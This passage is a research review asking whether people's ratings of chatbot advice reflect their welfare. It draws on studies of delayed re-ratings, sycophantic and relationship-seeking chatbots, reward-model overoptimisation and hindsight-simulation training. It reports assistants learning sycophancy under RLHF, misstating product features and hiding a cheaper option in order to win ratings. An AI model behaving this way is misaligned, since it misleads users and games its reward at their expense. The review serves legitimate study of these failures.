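BITE matches a conversation to an email only if more than half of all the different words in the two texts appear in both. If each text contains 100 different words, they need 67 in common. Many relevant emails will fail this test, and an email that passes doesn't prove that the user acted on the answer.

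Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a shift at least as large as the one observed if ratings had no real tendency to move in one direction.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
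| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most of the revisions were unfavourable, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, yet the change was not significant, probably because the test counted each person, rather than each rating, as one observation. Four people whose average clarity ratings all fell would give a p-value of 0.068. Counting people is the right approach, since one disillusioned user can lower many ratings, but it makes the results depend on a handful of people.

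The interviews illustrate what a second rating can add. One participant, an estate agent, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, then revised her rating after a colleague replied that the policy no longer applied. Another discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It shows that software can collect second ratings during ordinary life, but it doesn't show that these are more accurate than the first ratings. The researchers did not measure outcomes, and they acknowledge that hindsight bias could explain some of the revisions. About 69% of the conversations they captured were about homework, and two days is far too soon to judge career advice.

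Asking people whether they would rate an answer differently may also have changed their opinions by prompting them to look for faults. One participant said the surveys had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was. No comparison group rated answers twice without a related email in between, so the ratings might have fallen anyway. Ratings that start near the top of a scale also have more room to fall than to rise.

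People's views of a chatbot can change because they keep using it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how useful and competent they found it had more to do with repeated use than with whether it tailored its answers to them. A second rating may therefore differ from the first partly because the user has become more familiar with the chatbot, regardless of how the advice turned out.

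A general fall in ratings would not matter for pairwise comparisons. If the woman's trust in answer A drops from 5 to 4 and her trust in B drops from 4 to 3, she still prefers A. Comparisons would be affected if people changed their minds about which answer is better, but BITE collected ratings of single answers, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Asking about pairs would also be difficult, because after resigning she knows a good deal about what follows from A but is still guessing about B.

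### Ranking advice by its expected benefit

Researchers can ask raters to predict the consequences of advice instead of waiting for them. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, raters saw two popular replies from the forum, one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5, without knowing who wrote them.

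The 161 raters ranked the four answers twice, once for overall effectiveness and once for how much the person would benefit in the long run, imagining that the person followed the advice consistently for a few months. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, so the data resemble what developers collect.

The two rankings broadly agreed. Both AI models ranked above both Reddit replies on each question, and their lead was larger for long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about level overall. GPT-4o ranked slightly higher for long-term benefit, but the difference could be due to chance.

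There was less agreement in a second experiment, in which 49 raters ranked edited answers to 25 of the posts. The original answers came from either Reddit or GPT-4o, and an AI model had edited them either on its own or by following raters' suggestions from the first experiment. The Reddit replies that the AI edited on its own ranked highest for overall effectiveness, but GPT-4o's answers edited the same way ranked highest for long-term benefit. With so few raters, this reversal could be due to chance.

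Length may have affected the result. When the AI edited Reddit replies on its own, they grew from an average of 113 words to 317. When it followed raters' suggestions, they averaged 120 words, and these shorter versions came last on both questions.

Kumar and colleagues compare average rankings but do not report how often a rater put the same two answers in the same order both times. Averages can stay the same even when many raters switch. If 55% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y on each question, it could be that no raters switched, or that as many as 90% did, half of them in each direction.

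Even perfect agreement between the two rankings would not show that overall ratings predict benefit. The same people gave both rankings in one sitting, after reading the same texts, so a rater swayed by length the first time would probably be swayed again. Kumar and colleagues call the raters experts because they worked in jobs such as teaching, coaching and human resources, but admit the term is loose. None of the raters knew the person who asked for help or found out what that person did next.

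Raters can spot some kinds of bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. But while raters can recognize a poor justification by reading it, they can't tell from reading advice to get up early whether someone will still be following it months later.

Ratings of long-term benefit are harder to check against outcomes because raters were told to imagine that the person follows the advice consistently, but also to consider how feasible and motivating the advice is. Suppose a strict timetable saves ten hours a week for anyone who keeps to it, and an easier one saves three. If 20% of people keep to the strict timetable and 80% keep to the easier one, the strict timetable saves an average of 2 hours a week per person and the easier one saves 2.4. A rater who assumes that everyone follows the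 advice will choose the strict timetable, but one who thinks about motivation may choose the easier one. Only a follow-up would show how many people keep to each.

### Perceived and measured speed at work

In programming, researchers can time the work instead of relying on forecasts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on (METR, 2026). For each task, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI tools.

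Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%), yet they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%.

The developers made these judgements after finishing the work and recording how long it took, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Ratings made in hindsight therefore also need to be checked against outcomes.

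The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so its main result is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. A trial of advice could have the same problem if the people who most like one assistant refuse to use the other, because it would lose the participants with the strongest preferences.

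Developers also care about more than speed. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI makes the work less tiring, developers may have good reason to prefer it even when it takes longer. The first trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but it doesn't show that the tool made their lives worse.

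Even if developers overestimate AI's benefit on every task, they may still rank the tasks correctly by how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a forum post, estimates from the second trial's data that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers made these forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the result.

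The difference is small and comes from data with all the faults METR describes. Developers also tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the data lack some of the cases where their forecasts would have been easiest to check. But pairwise comparisons depend on this ability to rank options. If the woman is equally over-optimistic about answers A and B, she can still pick the better one. She may pick the worse one if A's warmth makes her more over-optimistic about resigning than B's dryness makes her about staying until she finds another job.

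## Do the chatbots that people like at first serve them after weeks of use?

If the woman picks answer A because it is warm, and a developer trains on many choices like hers, she will get warm answers every time she comes back. Her rating of one answer can't show how warm answers affect her over weeks of use. Several recent trials come closer to showing this because they followed people for three to six weeks.

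Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may check their phone more and more while enjoying it less and less. A brief rating mostly records liking, and the patterns of use that companies track are closer to wanting, but neither is the same as welfare.

### One model, five degrees of friendliness

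*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compares five versions of one model that differ in how much they sound like a friend. The friendlier style, called "relationship-seeking", includes jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. The "relationship-avoiding" style is cold and formal.

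The researchers controlled the style with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues took Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download, and thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They used the pairs to train one more list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it at the model's 31st layer makes relationship-seeking replies more probable, and subtracting it makes them less probable. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

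steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0. The trials used that setting along with two friendlier ones (0.5 and 1) and two colder ones (−0.5 and −1).

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models with written instructions changed style sharply, while the steered model hardly changed. But steering also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

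In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version of the model, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and a type of topic (emotional matters or UK policy). In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers paid people to return, and 91% of those who started the four weeks of conversations finished. The late ratings therefore include those of people who might otherwise have got bored and left.

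### Liking

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people coming to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. These effects are causal, because people were randomly assigned to the versions.

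A developer who chose by first ratings would have picked the style that people still found more engaging a month later, but would have overestimated its advantage almost threefold. That error matters when engagement has to be weighed against something else, because a developer might accept some extra flattery for 11 points of engagingness but not for 4.

People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version (λ = 0.5) best and were put off by the most effusive one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.28.

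The results also depended on which quality people rated. Besides rating how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, people rated how helpful it was. The relationship-seeking versions scored only 0.2 points higher on helpfulness, which is consistent with no difference, and the comparison did not change detectably over the month.

But asking about helpfulness doesn't always remove the appeal of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no chatbot. The sycophantic version agreed with users, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned what users said. The researchers picked personal situations in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep,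 and people with a chatbot had 12 conversations about them over three weeks.

People rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and intended more strongly to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood by it, while most of their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. So people's liking for a friendly chatbot faded in one trial, but their liking for a sycophantic one mostly held up in the other. The trials used different models, questions and numbers of conversations, so this doesn't prove that people tire of friendliness sooner than of agreement.

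In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles without labels. Each person had three exchanges with each chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic style was picked by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who picked another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The procedure is close to how developers collect comparisons, and the result suggests that people can prefer a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its advice.

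People's ratings also depend on what they wanted beforehand. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. The main comparison covers 944 people in two experiments. People who had wanted the chatbot rated the conversation more highly if they got the chatbot than if they got a stranger. Those who had wanted a human rated empathy and enjoyment similarly in both cases, but were slightly more satisfied with the chatbot.

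An AI grader rated the chatbot's replies equally empathic whether or not people had wanted a chatbot, so the difference seems to come from the raters. This doesn't show that letting people choose makes the support better, because people who choose a chatbot differ from people who choose a human, and the study randomized only the partner. The randomization was also imperfect, because the software gave the chatbot to anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human partner.

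Arena's voters have also chosen to talk to chatbots, so they may be easier to please than most people. That would distort comparisons between chatbots and humans more than comparisons between two chatbots.

### Wanting

Every Friday, people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Those who used relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot scored 6 points higher out of 100 than those who used relationship-avoiding ones. Sadness rose in all groups, by about 2 points a week on average. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. Both changes were faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

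Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. They may have been reacting to the end of the study rather than becoming steadily more attached. The trial is good evidence that a friendlier style causes more attachment, but weaker evidence that attachment keeps growing.

After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-session trial, the corresponding difference a month later was 1 point and could have been due to chance. Each trial can show what the chatbot's style caused, but differences between the trials may have other causes, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

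At the end, people could stop immediately or spend a little longer saying goodbye to the chatbot, for no extra pay. This was the only measure of people's attachment that required them to give something up. After four weeks, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about double those of people who had only one session. On average, though, there was no detectable difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

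Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's feelings changed over time. For 45% of people, liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it both rose. Another 23% came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder to stop using it, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed this pattern. But calling all of that 23% dependent would exaggerate considerably, because the researchers sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one.

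Wanting to use a chatbot can also mean turning to it instead of a person. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in a 28-day study with OpenAI. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, randomly assigning them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and analysed data from 981 people. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could say yes to both.

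| Daily topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

No group went without ChatGPT, but people who discussed non-personal topics hardly changed their preferences, which suggests that the kind of conversation mattered. Random assignment supports a causal reading, but dropout and exclusions removed many of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Among those who remained, the personal group started out 11 percentage points keener on AI than the non-personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

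The study also recorded whom people said they would talk to, not whom they talked to. A change of preference isn't necessarily a bad sign. Someone might expect ChatGPT to be useless with personal problems, then learn that it helps. We would need to know how people fared to distinguish such learning from a habit that does them no good.

### Welfare

Kirk and colleagues gave people questionnaires before and after the four weeks on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. People with relationship-seeking versions ended up no healthier emotionally than people with relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (uncertainty range −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

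These results are causal, but they are not evidence of harm. The range for emotional health rules out both a sizeable loss and a sizeable gain. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the largest plausible effect in either direction would be one point. A developer who chose the friendlier style because of its first ratings would have made no detectable difference to users' health over the month. Users' first ratings could not have identified a healthier style, because neither style was detectably healthier on these measures.

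The trial also compared two styles of chatbot with each other, so it could have found no difference between them even if daily conversations had helped everyone or hurt everyone. The researchers asked for 5 to 10 minutes of conversation a day. At home, someone who wants more of a chatbot may talk to it for two hours a night and lose sleep or time with friends, and the trial can't show the effects of that much use. An average for the general public also doesn't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

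People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did about as well as people in the single-session trial, while those who discussed politics did better, so the gap may reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from discussing emotions. This explanation relies on a comparison between trials, and people were not randomly assigned between them. The UK government's trial of a single advice session also found no lasting benefit from discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby.

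Questionnaires about the past few weeks can miss brief pleasures. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood was 2.5 points out of 100 better right after a conversation with relationship-seeking versions, though this benefit shrank over the month. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot and 193 wrote journal entries on the same topics. On nine of the 12 topics, people were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, and the gap was largest for painful topics such as guilt and depression.

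The chatbot may not explain all of the difference in happiness. People talked to it for about five minutes per topic but wrote in the journal for only about one, so the journal group rated their happiness sooner after recalling something painful. The journal entries also averaged just 12 words, which makes journaling a weak comparison. Still, a hedonist would count a few happier minutes as a gain even if they didn't show up on a questionnaire a month later. Whether that gain outweighs later harm depends on how long it lasts, and Heffner and colleagues measured happiness only within a single session.

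The clearest sign of harm comes from the sycophancy trial. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as before, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and family came to seem less satisfying compared with a chatbot that so easily made them feel understood.

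Because people were randomly assigned to the chatbots, this difference, if it is real, was caused by the chatbot's style. But it is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. The comparison is again between chatbots, so it doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without one. Mood and other measures of emotional well-being did not differ between the three versions. Even so, the style that most people picked after a few exchanges left a different group of people slightly less happy with human company. The researchers did not follow the people who made the choice, so nobody knows whether those most drawn to flattery were also most affected by it.

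A chatbot can also do some good over several weeks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks students how they feel and suggests activities, such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. In autumn 2024 they randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions either to use the app for six weeks or to wait.

By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive mood than the waiting group, by a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness had fallen faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had improved more. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing declined in the waiting group but held steady among app users. The app had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

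Access to the app probably caused these gains, but the chatbot itself may not have. Students with the app may have answered more cheerfully because they knew they were getting help, and Cachia and colleagues gave the waiting group no comparable activity. The evidence for each individual gain is fairly weak, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third author holds shares in it.

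Despite those doubts, the trial is a reason not to generalise from Kirk and colleagues' result to all chatbots. Flourish directs people back to their friends, and tuning a chatbot only to be likeable wouldn't particularly favour that behaviour. But the trial tested only one app, so it can't show whether students would have initially rated Flourish above a more flattering rival.

Only one of these studies lasted long enough to inform the woman's decision. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

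Zhang and colleagues did not decide who used chatbots or how much, so their study is observational. After they adjusted for people's starting well-being and later chatbot use, initial use did not directly predict well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through later use. They measured later use in the same survey as later well-being and time with other people, so they can't tell which came first.

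The 743 people who did not return add to the uncertainty. Most had left the recruitment website, and about nine in ten of the participants still on it returned. But those who returned had lower well-being at the start and were more often single. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences of this kind that they had measured. The remaining link could mean that chatbots draw people away from their friends. It could equally mean that people who have lost touch with their friends turn to chatbots, in which case heavy use would result from their unhappiness rather than cause it.

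## What happens to the match between ratings and welfare when a system is trained on the ratings?

The trials of friendly and sycophantic chatbots compared styles that researchers had picked in advance. Developers who train on ratings instead reward whatever scores well, so the system drifts towards any feature that raises the score. As a result, ratings may stop being a reliable guide to how good its answers are for users.

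This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't explain why or how much the measure worsens, but a simple example can.

### How a good rating goes bad

Suppose an answer's rating, R, is the sum of W and B. W is how much the answer improves the welfare of the person who asked. B is the answer's appeal, which covers everything else raters like, such as warmth or length. We measure W and B relative to their averages, so an average answer scores zero on both. Assume also that, across a system's answers before training, W and B are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

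If we know only that an answer has rating r, our best guess at its effect on welfare is a fixed share of r:

expected W = r × cov(W, R) / var(R)

Variance, var, is the standard deviation squared, and covariance, cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Because R = W + B,

cov(W, R) = var(W) + cov(W, B)

var(R) = var(W) + var(B) + 2 × cov(W, B)

Before training, cov(W, B) is 0, so cov(W, R) is 1 and var(R) is 1 + 1 = 2. The standard deviation of R is the square root of 2, or 1.41. An answer two standard deviations above average therefore has a rating of 2.83. On average, half of that is welfare, so the expected W is 1.41.

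Now suppose training leads the system to try much more flattery, and the standard deviation of B grows to 3. Then var(R) is 1 + 9 = 10, and the standard deviation of R is 3.16. An answer two standard deviations above the mean has a rating of 6.32, but on average only a tenth of that is welfare, so expected W falls to 0.63.

Finally, suppose that W and B also have a correlation of −0.5, so that more appealing answers tend to help less. Their covariance is −0.5 × 1 × 3 = −1.5, so cov(W, R) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and var(R) = 1 + 9 − 3 = 7. An answer rated two standard deviations above average has a rating of 5.29. Its expected W is 5.29 × (−0.5/7) = −0.38, so it probably does the person less good than an average answer.

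| Situation | Rating two standard deviations up | Expected W | Chance that the higher-rated of two answers helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.83 | 1.41 | 75% |
| Appeal varies three times as much | 6.32 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Appeal also conflicts with welfare | 5.29 | −0.38 | 44% |

A developer who saw only the ratings would think that the best answers had improved greatly.

Both changes are needed for higher ratings to predict lower welfare. With a correlation of −0.5 but no extra variation in appeal, expected W would still be 1.00. At that correlation, expected W becomes negative only when the standard deviation of B exceeds 2.

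We have good reason to expect some conflict between appeal and welfare. A sentence that reassures the woman with the difficult manager takes the place of one about her savings, and what she most wants to hear may help her least. Selecting answers by rating also makes W and B negatively correlated even when they were uncorrelated before. Among the top tenth of answers by rating in the first row of the table, their correlation is about −0.71, because most of these answers are high in one and few are high in both.

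The example leaves out the benefits of training, such as InstructGPT getting better at following instructions, which presumably also raised W. The figures therefore show how ratings can stop matching welfare, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Evidence that the true score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues use the same formula to make the more hopeful point that if independent noise were a rating's only fault, true quality would always rise with the rating, though more slowly. They then test whether true quality does rise this way.

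*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model in their place and treating its scores as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth were kept for checking and the rest were used to train smaller reward models. A language model was then optimised against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. The paper calls the later stage overoptimisation, and mentions that researchers have seen the same rise and fall when they train directly on comparisons without a reward model.

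One of Gao and colleagues' methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the change in the true score fitted a simple curve:

change in true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write, α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly that improvement slows. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well for choices among up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models both gave higher true scores.

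However, the "truth" in this experiment was itself a model that InstructGPT's developers had trained to predict quick human ratings. The experiment therefore shows how far training can drift from what raters like. Any gap between what raters like and what is good for people would add to that drift.

The harm from training on ratings also depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider the usual safeguard, a penalty that keeps the trained system close to the original. If errors are independent of true utility and extreme errors are very rare, relaxing the penalty can raise utility without limit, as long as utility has no ceiling. If extreme errors are more common, a system can earn an enormous reward while doing no more good than before training. Kwa and colleagues' tests of two public reward models suggest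 that extreme errors are rare. But they also think errors in practice probably aren't independent of utility, in which case the first result no longer applies.

Sycophancy is the clearest example of an error that isn't independent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a system agree more often with users' false beliefs. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

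Suppose the woman wrongly believes that she can claim unemployment benefit straight after resigning. Before training, the assistant agrees with her 20% of the time, and the reward is one point higher for answers that agree with her than for answers that correct her. Training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72, which raises its share to 40%. Stronger training, with β at 3, raises it to 83%. If the reward were instead one point higher for correcting her, training with β at 1 would cut agreement to 8%, and stronger training would cut it further.

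To see which tendency is more common, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models, which learn from ratings. Corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30 to 40%. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Still, a model was more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than before it.

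Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that sycophancy will be worse when users rate the answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistakes their questions contain. If this is right, having users do the rating solves the problem of contractors who don't know the user, but rewards sycophancy more.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

Someone who rates advice straight away has to judge it by the future she expects, and the advice can change what she expects. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory and a training method on this observation.

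An answer has two kinds of value. Its foresight value is how well the person expects things to go after reading it. Its hindsight value is how well things can be expected to go given the state of the world, or the best available model of it, whatever the answer led her to believe.

Suppose finding a job before the woman's savings run out is worth +1, failing to find one is worth −1, and her real chance is 40%. The hindsight value of resigning is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If answer A convinces her that her chance is 90%, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on immediate ratings rewards the assistant for raising her hopes, whether or not her prospects improve.

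RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) removes the reward for sounding confident. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the person decides to do and what happens next, and the rater sees this outcome before judging. The simulation does not use the assistant's claims to determine the facts of the world, so only 40% of the simulated job searches succeed, however confident answer A sounds. Confidence lowers the assistant's rating when it leads people to resign who should have stayed.

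Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant can't change the simulation's errors by misleading the user. That seems right about false hopes, but training on an inaccurate simulation could still lead the assistant to give bad advice. If 80% of job searches succeeded in the simulation, training would favour "resign now" for almost everyone, even if the assistant never exaggerated.

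The method was tested on shopping assistants. A simulated customer wanted a product with one essential feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and preferred to pay less. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, and buying a product without the essential feature gave −1. Buying a suitable product gave a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying more than necessary gave less than 1.

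Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on ratings that the simulated customers gave right after the conversation. During training, satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of those customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. In one conversation, an assistant trained this way recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had didn't include the resolution.

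With hindsight ratings, satisfaction ended lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. With a much smaller model as the simulator, utility was still 0.12.

The strength of the training also mattered. A gentler method, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, brought satisfaction to 0.95 and utility to −0.51. The method that brought utility to −0.71 keeps generating new answers and adjusting them to raise their scores from a reward model, so it has more chances to find what raters like.

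### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

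| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are practically equal, so they would not help a developer choose between the assistants. The RLHS assistant does clearly better on every other measure.

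The study also provides evidence on whether ratings predict welfare among users of the same system. People who gave the RLHS assistant higher immediate ratings tended to get more utility, but there was no detectable link among people who used the RLHF assistant. If both calculations used all 100 people in each group, the p-values imply correlations with magnitudes of about 0.34 and 0.07, a difference near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. Still, the pattern matches the worked example, in which training on the ratings makes them a weaker guide to welfare.

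Participants in the study got the benefit of hindsight only minutes after their choice. Half finished the whole session in under five minutes, and at the end they learned whether a product met a requirement. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the television. The researchers had also set the requirement, so a good result was clearly defined, whereas the woman may not know for a year whether resigning was a mistake. The study is good evidence that training on immediate ratings can reward false claims when users can't check them, but it provides little evidence about advice whose effects take months to appear.

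Even in the shop, hindsight feedback missed some failures. In one simulated conversation, an RLHS assistant told a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them, when a $770 model had them too. After buying the $950 model, the customer would have found that the racks were adjustable and been satisfied, despite paying $180 more than necessary. Feedback based only on the option someone chose can't penalise an assistant for hiding a better one.

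### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, drawn from Anthropic's records for one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, such as those in which Claude confirmed someone's theory that relatives were spying on him, pronounced a partner "toxic", or wrote a string of messages for a user to send word for word. The study did not follow up with the users.

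Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people ask for the sort of advice the woman wanted.

To find out whether users liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample average.

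Where the text suggested that harm had already happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who seemed to have judged or acted against their own values gave far fewer. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret, though regret was often how they identified these cases. People in the shopping study similarly lowered their ratings once they found out that the assistant had misled them, but people who never find out have no reason to do so.

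These are correlations, and they involve the risk of harm rather than demonstrated harm. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People who bother to rate may also differ from those who don't.

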